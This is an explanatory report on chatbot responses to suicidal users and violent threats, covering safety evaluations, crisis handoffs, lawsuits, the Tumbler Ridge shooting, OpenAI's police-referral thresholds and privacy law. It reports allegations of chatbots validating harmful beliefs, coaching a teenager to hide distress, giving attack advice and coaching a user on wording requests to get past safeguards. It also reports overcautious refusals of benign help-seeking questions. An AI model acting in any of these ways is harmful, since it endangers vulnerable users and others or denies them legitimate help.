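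The study has important limits. The researchers sent each message without any surrounding conversation, and they used developers' interfaces, which don't show the banners that users see. The grader was gpt-4o-mini, one of the models under test. It gave its own replies the lowest average score, so its grades were probably not biased towards them, but they fell within one point of a human rater's only 84% of the time, compared with 95% for two human raters.

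In Anthropic's own tests, its models did worse over several exchanges than on single messages. The company's December figures show that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios with several exchanges. For the previous top model, Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The company ran all these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai, so the public product may do somewhat better.

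The broadest comparison, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026), tested six products through their public interfaces. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They tested three Character.AI characters (a therapist, a best friend and a bully), which brought the total to eight chatbots. They also created six fictional users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, and wrote two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. A language model played each version in ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 960 conversations.

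A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care, and seven protective ones, such as giving the user crisis resources. The main measure was the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | Average harmful instances per conversation |
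|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | about 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Character.AI's therapist character crossed the threshold more often than its bully character, which is alarming because a suicidal user is far more likely to confide in a therapist. Coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) and 82.9% for the general chatbots. Nearly half of the conversations with Claude and GPT-5.5, the best performers, contained at least one harmful instance.

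When the user had a plan, some chatbots became more careful and others less careful. GPT-5.5's share of conversations above the harm threshold fell from 23.3% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful instances rose from 6 to 18. Chatbots did not always reply safely when they recognised the danger. Grok recognised it in 85% of conversations but still crossed the harm threshold in nearly as many.

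GPT-5.4 was the only judge, so these numbers depend on its accuracy. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check its marks against the transcripts. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most when users of companion apps had a plan. Liao and colleagues revised the definitions afterwards. They warn that the judge may be more sensitive to explicit talk of suicide, which would exaggerate the difference between the two stages. The fictional users live in Singapore and sometimes write in Singlish, and the three characters can't represent the tens of millions on Character.AI. Still, the judge alone is unlikely to account for a difference as large as that between 10% and 92.5%.

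Neither evaluation involved real users, so neither can show whether a better reply makes anyone more likely to seek help.

### Why a displayed number is a weak handoff

A person in crisis who is shown a helpline number has to decide to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again to a stranger. Google's one-touch panel means they don't have to dial. Google did not mention any transfer of the conversation in its announcement, and Anthropic tells users that helplines receive nothing from Claude, so callers still have to explain everything again.

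Neither company's announcement gives the share of users who tap the panel or banner, or the share who reach a counsellor. The lawsuits offer a few individual cases. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and Google makes a similar claim about a user in a case described below. These cases are public because both users died, so they can't be used to estimate how often referrals work. They do show that a company can repeat a referral many times without learning that it has failed.

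Research on psychiatric care suggests where people drop out on the way to treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a model with a series of filters: someone has to recognise the problem, the person has to disclose it, they have to be referred, and the service has to be within reach. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Chatbots have made disclosure easier, and a banner makes referral almost automatic, but a banner does much less about the cost, waiting and fear of hospital that stop people after a referral.

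Some users would also rather keep talking to the AI than to a person, which Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a follow-up to Saltz and Leibowicz's primer, lists among the main obstacles to an effective handoff. Ending the chat may cut off the only conversation these users were willing to have, but they have less reason to turn to a person while the chatbot remains pleasant to talk to.

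In a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, which Saltz and Leibowicz cite, four mental health professionals defined five things a chatbot should do: acknowledge the risk, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name specific services and invite them to continue talking. Few of the six chatbots tested offered practical support or kept the conversation open. A later study found that one open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated.

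Excessive caution can keep a chatbot from referring users to help. In 2025, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, compared three chatbots. ChatGPT did not answer when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and Gemini did not answer when asked how many Americans die by suicide each year.

### What a warm handoff would require

On 5 and 6 March 2026, Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices to discuss suicide and self-harm. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Crisis Text Line, as well as clinicians and people who had been suicidal. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants called the warm handoff a "core design problem that remains largely unsolved" and thought shared standards could bring quick progress.

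Outside groups made similar demands. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation asks for a warm handoff to services such as Crisis Text Line or 988 whenever a young person shows acute distress. According to Inflection Weekly's *Issue #007* (2026), suicide-prevention bodies at the World Health Assembly in May called for an "adequately resourced handoff to a trained person" instead of a disclaimer or a list of hotlines.

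In a warm handoff, the chatbot might ask Daniel whether he would like to talk to a counsellor now and offer to write a three-line summary, which he could edit or delete. A counsellor would join him in the same window. The chatbot would stay until the counsellor had written to him, and the crisis line would then confirm to the company that the two were in contact. Facebook tested part of this through Messenger in 2017.

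Daniel would have to consent to the summary as well as the connection. He would also need to know what the counsellor might do. According to Anthropic's help page, helplines generally keep conversations confidential but may make an exception for an immediate, serious risk. Some people will decline when they read that. Hiding it would lead more of them to talk to a counsellor the first time, but fewer would come back after an unwanted police visit.

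Location is less of an obstacle than it is for active rescue, because a chat service only needs to know Daniel's country and language. The company's software already roughly guesses his country when it chooses a helpline.

Crisis lines also need enough counsellors. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning contacted a crisis line, lines around the world would receive 120,000 more contacts a week. At the time, 988 was handling roughly 150,000 a week. Many of these users may already be calling, and no single country's line would take all of them. But even a modest increase would strain services that already keep people waiting, and a warm handoff that works would send those services more people than a banner does.

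Crisis services have so far discussed the principles of this more than the numbers. In May 2026 Crisis Text Line joined the International Association for Suicide Prevention and two other organisations in calling for suicide prevention to be built into AI tools. EIN Presswire's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026) reports their warning that such tools are becoming the first point of contact for people in suicidal distress. The phrase "adequately resourced" in the demand at the World Health Assembly suggests concern about who would pay.

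Google's charitable arm, Google.org, pledged $30 million over three years to help hotlines around the world increase their capacity. That is $10 million a year, about a fifth of the average annual value of the latest federal contract to run 988 in the United States. Google also expanded its work with ReflexAI, whose software trains crisis staff and volunteers in simulated conversations. Better training tools may help hotlines prepare new counsellors faster, but hotlines still have to recruit them.

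The last requirement is a way to learn whether the user reached the crisis line. The line could return a yes or no without revealing what the person said. Even without the line's cooperation, a chatbot could ask in its next message whether the user got through. *Between Help and Harm* required this kind of follow-up for its top score on suicidal messages. Participants in the March workshop suggested that a trusted third party hold sensitive conversation data for research. Such an archive could show which referrals people follow, but it would also gather very private conversations in one place.

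### When a flag reaches nobody

In most of these systems, the user is the only person who learns that the software has detected a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some cases of imminent threat to oneself may go to a human review team. As of winter 2026, they knew of no company that reported suicidal users to the police.

When Anthropic's classifier detects a risk, the response published in the protocol is the banner. When a user or an outsider reports a concern, the company follows internal procedures and assesses how specific and imminent the risk is. If a mother writes to Anthropic about her son, the company should therefore assess his case, while the same signs in his own messages might produce only a banner. The protocol does not list what the company can do after an assessment.

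The clearest allegation about unread flags outside OpenAI concerns Google. Joel Gavalas sued the company in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a Florida man. According to the lawsuit, Jonathan came to believe in missions that Gemini invented for him, one of which took him to a site near an airport to intercept a truck that never arrived. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, Google's moderation system put 38 "sensitive query" markers on his account between August and early October 2025, but the company did not restrict the account and no employee read the exchanges.

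Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", according to Fortune (2026). If so, Gemini continued the conversation after detecting a risk, whatever its guidelines said about stopping. The reply also doesn't address the allegation about staff, since a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline without any employee knowing.

The complaint counts 38 markers but also alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which is hard to reconcile. The markers covered violence and illegal activity as well as self-harm, so perhaps the system labelled the messages as sensitive without treating any of them as a suicide risk. Whether a person saw them is also less certain than the complaint suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's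 human reviewers.

The suits against Character.AI focus more on the company's lack of response to users in crisis than on warnings it ignored. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, expressed suicidal thoughts as her mental health declined, according to her family's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center. They allege that the company neither intervened nor pointed her to help. Character.AI told CBS News that it invests heavily in safety and has released self-harm resources and features for minors.

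EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) summarises a newer lawsuit, which its lawyers filed on 4 November on behalf of a 13-year-old girl. She began using AI Mode, a Gemini-powered feature of Google's search engine, on a school laptop in December 2025. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The suit alleges that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family, and that no alert went to her parents or the school. Gemini's hotline panel, introduced in April, would not have alerted them either. Had they known, her parents and teachers could have acted even if she never called a crisis line.

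## February to October 2026: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been writing about gun violence. Employees reviewed the conversations, considered telling the Canadian police, and banned the account instead. On 10 February 2026 the owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school and died by suicide. OpenAI has since said it would now report such an account, and it made more than 200 reports to the authorities between July and September 2026.

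### What OpenAI confirmed and what others reported

OpenAI gave its version of events in O'Leary (2026), a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February. An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company had already told journalists that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a news report on the website of a Maryland government security centre.

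The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, described a dispute inside OpenAI. According to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar had written about gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. The Next Web (2026) reports that some of them recommended doing so, but the company's leaders decided against it. Fortune (2026), summarising the same story, attributes the decision to the employees themselves. O'Leary's letter mentions neither a disagreement nor a decision by executives.

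Plaintiffs suing OpenAI make stronger claims. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that families of the victims sued in April, alleging that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that on 2 September people who had been at the school, including students, filed 30 more complaints accusing executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety. The plaintiffs allege that an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that leaders vetoed this. They say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision (Claims Journal, 2026).

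British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September and alleged that Sam Altman was among the leaders who had overruled the safety team. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), so the suit does not independently confirm the newspaper's account.

The fix OpenAI needed depends on why it didn't report the case to police. If trained investigators thought the case fell below the threshold, lowering the threshold would help. If they wanted to report it and executives stopped them, a lower threshold would help only if executives followed it.

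### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

In September the American magazine Mother Jones described what it said were conversations from both of the shooter's accounts, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly closed the first account because she asked about mass killings at a famous, real shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly gave her tactical advice and told her how to word her requests to get past its safeguards. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not answer The Canadian Press' requests for comment on the article. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave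 Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, from November, which alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on weapons and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

If the September article is accurate, the user had named a real place, so the reviewers in June 2025 had more specific information than OpenAI's letter suggests. Naming a place doesn't prove the user had a plan, since someone can set a fantasy in a famous mall without meaning to go there.

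OpenAI seems to deserve less sympathy in the second account. The reviewers had a hard judgement to make in June, but afterwards a user the company had already banned for violence was apparently discussing it again, and nobody there realised who she was. The letter doesn't say whether the software flagged any of those later conversations. If she presented her requests as hypothetical, they would have looked much like the fiction that causes so many false alarms, and only her history would have set them apart.

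Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a worrying person is likely to become violent, were not surprised that Van Rootselaar came back. One said in an April article in Mother Jones (2026) that people often get around an account ban and keep going. In a recent case, someone who had evaded a ban used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email addresses. A Canadian law enforcement source thought OpenAI had banned her to limit its own risk and had left her free to use another chatbot. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and most of the magazine's interviewees were anonymous, but Van Rootselaar's second account supports their point about bans.

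### Contact with police after the attack

OpenAI met British Columbia government officials on 11 February, the day after the shooting, and did not mention that it knew of worrying conversations. The source for this is *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history*, an article in the partisan outlet The Post Millennial that cites a statement by the province. OpenAI's staff may not yet have connected the attacker with the banned account. The company began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) a day later, according to the broadcaster CBC. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had approached it after the attack, and said in September that every company it had asked for information had complied.

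Two people died in an earlier shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says that it learned of the attack later that month, found an account it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to police, as it did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to the Florida television station WCTV, the suspect's conversations included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court. In both cases the police received evidence for an investigation, but a report before the attack might have given them a chance to intervene.

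It is uncertain whether a report in June 2025 would have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge. Mother Jones lists many earlier warnings: Van Rootselaar had had suicidal thoughts, doctors had hospitalised her against her will, and police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. Police had also once taken guns from the home and later returned them, although she used other guns in the attack. Officers who already knew about the fire, the hospital stays and the guns could have learned far more from the chats than OpenAI's reviewers could, so a report might have made a difference even after so many earlier warnings.

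Altman apologised to the town in a letter that arrived 72 days after the shooting. He wrote of "the harm and irreversible loss" the community had suffered.

### The old threshold and the new one

In June 2025 OpenAI reported a user to police only when it found credible and imminent planning of violence, and the policy it published that August used similar language. Reviewers looking for a plan will naturally look for details such as the victims, method and date. A user who describes violence at length but never mentions a date can easily fall short of that threshold.

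O'Leary wrote in the letter that, under the revised criteria, someone "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack and still pose a potential risk of imminent violence. Reviewers can therefore consider everything the user has written, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help them with difficult cases. Reviewers used to check, roughly, whether the user had revealed a plan, and they now have to judge what the user might do.

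That is closer to how threat assessors work, but they have much better information. A threat assessment team gathers facts from several sources, because a relative, a teacher and a colleague may each have seen a different warning sign. OpenAI's reviewers usually have only what the user typed.

OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in the revision, which is hard to reconcile with the case. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI banned her first account. If that account would now count as showing an imminent risk, either OpenAI uses the word for dangers that may be most of a year away, or its reviewers can report people who seem dangerous without any sign of when they might act. Either reading could protect people, but both cover many more users than the ordinary meaning of "imminent" would.

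The date of the change is also vague. The letter says that OpenAI began working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If the company had already relaxed its criteria before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old ones. The letter says that OpenAI would report the account "if it were discovered today", but doesn't mention any review of past bans.

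### What OpenAI promised Canada

O'Leary wrote two days after OpenAI's representatives met Solomon and other ministers in Ottawa. The company promised to keep revising its criteria and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that a report would reach the right force quickly. It also promised to improve its detection of banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous, and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own region.

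The promise about returning users addresses the failure OpenAI admitted, but it is hard to keep because a banned person can use a new email address and perhaps another device. To recognise banned users reliably, OpenAI would need to collect more information about everyone. The letter didn't explain how the company would keep the promise.

OpenAI also offered to work with governments and other companies on best practices for law enforcement referrals, which suggests that the industry had no common standard. Threat assessors told Mother Jones that other companies' chatbots had also featured in urgent cases, though they would not name the chatbots. If each company sets its own threshold, the same conversation may lead one company to report the user to police and another only to ban them.

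### How OpenAI reviewed threats of violence in April 2026

On 28 April OpenAI published a description of its process. The stages run as follows:

1. ChatGPT should refuse requests that would help someone commit violence, while still answering neutral questions about history, the news or prevention.
2. Software analyses what users write and how they behave, and flags conversations or accounts that may be dangerous.
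3. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the conversation around it and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or send it for closer review.
4. If the user has committed an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
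5. Cases with signs of serious harm in the real world go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Only a small share of cases get this far.
6. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI's response to Van Rootselaar's first account went no further than a ban, which followed a discussion about the police that resembles the fifth stage. The fourth-stage measures that should have kept her out did not stop her from using a second account. If the reports about her later conversations are accurate, ChatGPT also failed at the first stage by answering questions it should have refused.

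A reporter had found a similar weakness two weeks before OpenAI published the description. On 14 April, the reporter opened a free account and pretended to plan a mass shooting (Mother Jones, May 2026). ChatGPT resisted at first, then gave extensive advice over about 20 minutes before it stopped cooperating. The later stages therefore have to work even when the chatbot fails to refuse, although one conversation can't show how often that happens.

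The April description leaves out how long any stage takes. OpenAI later set a goal of under an hour for human review for trusted contacts, but it gave no comparable goal for threats to others. OpenAI also didn't say who makes the final decision to call the police, which was the most obvious thing to clarify after a public dispute about whether executives had overruled investigators.

### What else would the lower threshold catch?

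OpenAI says it would now report the June 2025 account, but whoever reassessed the account knew what its owner had gone on to do, which made that decision easier. For a fairer test, OpenAI could mix Van Rootselaar's first account with several hundred others that it banned for violence in mid-2025, and ask reviewers who had never heard of her to apply the new criteria. This would show whether they would report her and how many other people they would also report. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe such a test.

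Plenty of people write about violence without planning any. OpenAI's April post mentions users who are trying to understand the news, who are afraid or angry, or who are writing fiction. The surrounding conversation will often show that a user is in one of these groups. It helps less with a teenager who hates his classmates and describes killing them but will never touch a gun, or with a man who returns to the same revenge fantasy every week. The Mother Jones reporter would also be a hard case, because a reviewer who saw only those 20 minutes would have good reason to call the police.

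To take invented numbers, suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 1,000 accounts much like Van Rootselaar's first one in one quarter, and two of the owners will attack someone within a year. Under a rule that requires a target, a means and a date, reviewers might report 20 accounts and miss both attackers. Under a more flexible rule they might report 200 and, if they judge well, include both, but the police would also receive the names of 198 people who were not going to attack anyone.

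Whether that is justified depends largely on how the police respond. A phone call or a quiet conversation with a parent would do little harm to most of the 198, and some of them may need help or be frightening someone without attacking them. An armed visit or an arrest would do much more harm. OpenAI controls how cautious its reviewers are, but not what officers do with a report.

People who work with such reports disagree about which mistake is more common. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organisations worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it", even after documenting their concern. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, said this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and police have often handled reports badly. Both can be right, because a company can report many harmless people and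 still miss the dangerous ones.

A lower threshold also doesn't help with conversations that the software never flags for a reviewer, and some conversations may be largely out of its reach. According to Mother Jones, more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that mostly keep OpenAI away from the content. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source called them "a total blind spot". One threat assessor said that most of the half-dozen recent chatbot cases he had worked on involved a risk of workplace violence, which makes this gap more worrying.

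### More than 200 reports in three months

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or a little over two a day.

This is a small number for a service with more than 900 million weekly users. At the same pace, OpenAI would make roughly one report a year for every million users. In 2018, Facebook's software led to about two wellness checks a year per million members. Those checks concerned suicide, which is far more common than planned attacks on others. OpenAI is clearly not reporting everyone who writes about violence to the police, but the low total doesn't show that the 200 people it chose were the right ones.

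The announcement gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the revised threshold raised the number of reports. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it also left out the countries involved, the number of specific threats and the number of arrests. The announcement didn't give the number of accounts that reviewers considered and decided not to report either, so the share they reported is unknown. It would be about half if they considered 400 accounts, and about one in 200 if they considered 40,000.

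OpenAI wrote that its reports were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested the man, and he spent 54 days in detention. He was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

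The Brazilian case may be the kind of killing that these reports should prevent. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had discouraged him, encouraged him or treated the exchange as a story. The case also isn't evidence about the third quarter. By 13 August he had been detained for 54 days, so his detention began around 20 June. OpenAI must therefore have reported him before July, and he can't be one of the 200.

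The same announcement introduced measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that could help an attacker when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) adds that ChatGPT will tell users less about past attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking.

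A pause gives the user less reason than a ban to open a new account, and OpenAI can still see what they do when they return. Ending a conversation may also interrupt someone who is working himself up. But neither measure brings in anyone who can help unless a reviewer also reads the conversation. OpenAI did not define the warning signs and said it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably", although it had assured Canada eight months earlier that it would now report Van Rootselaar's account.

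### When the police ask first

Governments also request user data from OpenAI. The table combines OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 with the totals on its transparency page for the first half of 2026. Non-content requests cover details such as a user's name, email address or payments, while content requests cover the conversations themselves.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
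|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 (65%) | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 (83%) | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 (10%) | 28 |

Emergency requests nearly tripled, but so did ordinary requests for account details, so the increase probably comes more from investigators learning that chatbot records exist than from a surge in emergencies. These figures exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only as a range (0 to 249 for the second half of 2025).

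OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the ten emergencies in 2025. The report doesn't give reasons for the other nine, though they matter to an officer looking for someone in danger. OpenAI may have doubted that lives were at risk, or the officers may have been unable to identify an account.

Police sent OpenAI fewer than five emergency requests for data a month in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI sent police about 67 reports a month in the third quarter. Officers can ask for data only if they already know of a threat, and often only the company knows of a threat that appears in a private conversation.

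### The report due in early 2027

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to dangers such as violence. It will also include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

OpenAI has not said which data it considers relevant. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing figures on reports to police by country, account bans or conversations that ChatGPT ends. The total number of reports would be of little use without the number of cases reviewers considered, the time from flag to report, and what the police found. OpenAI could ask police for at least a short answer on each case, such as whether officers located the person and thought the threat was real.

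Information about the attackers whom OpenAI did not report would be just as useful. After each serious attack by a ChatGPT user, the company could say whether its software had flagged the account, whether a person had read the conversations and why it had not called the police. Canada received most of those answers about Van Rootselaar's first account, but only after journalists had uncovered the story.

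OpenAI has chosen to publish a report on the second half of 2026, but it had already relaxed its criteria by February, so the report can't show what difference the change made. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the number of reports it made to police in 2025 under the old criteria.

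## 2025 and 2026: what privacy law allows and what new laws require

By its own count, OpenAI made about 200 police reports in the third quarter of 2026, all at its own discretion. Privacy laws in the United States, Canada and the European Union allow a company to pass on a user's words when a life is in danger, but leave the decision to the company. New laws in California and New York require some chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. A Canadian bill would require companies to disclose how they decide whom to report to police, but would not require them to report anyone.

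### Disclosing a user's words in an emergency

Under each of the laws below, the company makes the first judgement about the danger.

| Law | When it applies | Who can receive the information | Permitted or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | The company believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious physical injury | US federal, state and local agencies | Permitted |
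| Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act | An emergency threatens someone's life, health or security | Anyone who needs the information | Permitted, but the company must then tell the user in writing |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, "vital interests" | Disclosure is necessary to protect someone's life | Anyone who must have it for that purpose | Permitted |
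| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | A hosting company suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or courts | Required |

The American act generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from revealing them. The emergency exception, which FindLaw reproduces, covers danger to "any person", so it applies to suicide as well as murder. Until 2002 a company needed a reasonable belief in an "immediate danger", according to Justia's *2002 US Code* (2002). Congress then changed the test to a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate", so an honest but mistaken belief is now enough. The emergency must still require disclosure without delay. Disclosure is still optional, as it was under the older text in *§ 2702. Disclosure of Contents*, which provided that a company "may divulge" messages.

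The exception covers only government agencies, so OpenAI can send Daniel's messages to the police without his consent but needs his consent to send them to his sister or a privately run crisis line. The alert to his sister is lawful because he agreed to it when he named her.

Foreign police don't count as a government agency under the act either. That may be why OpenAI took the Brazilian farmer's case to the FBI. But a company may give customer records, such as a name and address, to anyone outside the American government.

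The act may not cover chatbots. Congress wrote it in 1986 for companies that carry messages between people or store files for customers, whereas a chatbot company is one side of the conversation. If a court treated the company as the recipient of users' messages, the act would restrict it much less.

The act provides little public oversight. Each year, the Attorney General must tell Congress how many accounts were the subject of voluntary emergency disclosures to the Justice Department (GPO, 2010). That count doesn't include companies' reports to local police.

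Canada's law lets a company tell anyone who needs the information, including a parent or a crisis line. But the company must notify the user in writing without delay, which could alert a user who has been planning a murder. A separate provision lets a company approach a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. That provision doesn't require it to notify the user.

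European law is harder to apply to suicide. Conversations about suicidal thoughts reveal information about health, which the General Data Protection Regulation protects more strictly than other personal data. A company can use the vital-interests exception for health information only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, for example because they are unconscious. A user who is typing full sentences probably doesn't qualify. The regulation is easier to apply to threats against others, because its preamble treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest of the company. Regulators can review these decisions afterwards and impose large fines.

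Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is the only one of these rules that requires a report. It applies to hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. Social networks clearly qualify. ChatGPT keeps old conversations and uploaded files for users to return to, which looks like hosting, but a company could argue that this storage is incidental to generating replies. The EU adopted the act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and the text doesn't mention chatbots.

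Even if Article 18 covers chatbots, it applies only to suspected crimes, and suicide generally isn't a crime. The duty begins only when the company becomes aware of information that raises such a suspicion. If an automated flag doesn't count as awareness, a company can avoid the duty by not employing human reviewers.

OpenAI's revised threshold for reporting users may test the limits of all these permissions, because the company says it would have led to a report on the Tumbler Ridge attacker about eight months before the shooting. A court might doubt that the danger was an emergency so long before the attack. In the United States, the good-faith test would probably still protect the company. OpenAI attributed its decision not to report the attacker in June 2025 to its threshold at the time, so privacy law does not explain that decision.

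### Does a therapist's duty to protect others apply to a company?

Therapists in many American states have less choice. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. About two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

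Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, a therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. The court accepted that this would breach confidentiality: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states impose a similar duty, while others allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

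Part of the court's reasoning applies directly to chatbot companies. A company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and the potential victim can't guard against a danger she hasn't heard of.

The rest is harder to apply to chatbot companies. American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The court made an exception because a therapist has taken on the patient, examines him and can influence what happens to him. A chatbot company has a contract with its users and can read months of their messages, but nobody there has met them. The argument for a duty is stronger when the chatbot plays a therapist, as ChatGPT did for Sophie Rottenberg, because the user may then confide in it as she would in a clinician.

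The court also judged therapists by what competent colleagues would have done. Reviewers at chatbot companies have no licence and no agreed professional standard. And ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist may have a few dozen patients. If OpenAI were liable for every attacker it failed to report, the easiest way to protect itself would be to report anyone who might conceivably be dangerous.

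California's rule for therapists might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge case anyway. Van Rootselaar reportedly asked about mass killings at a particular shopping mall, but people who might visit a mall are not obviously "reasonably identifiable" victims. Supporters of a reporting duty for chatbot companies therefore want a broader rule than California's.

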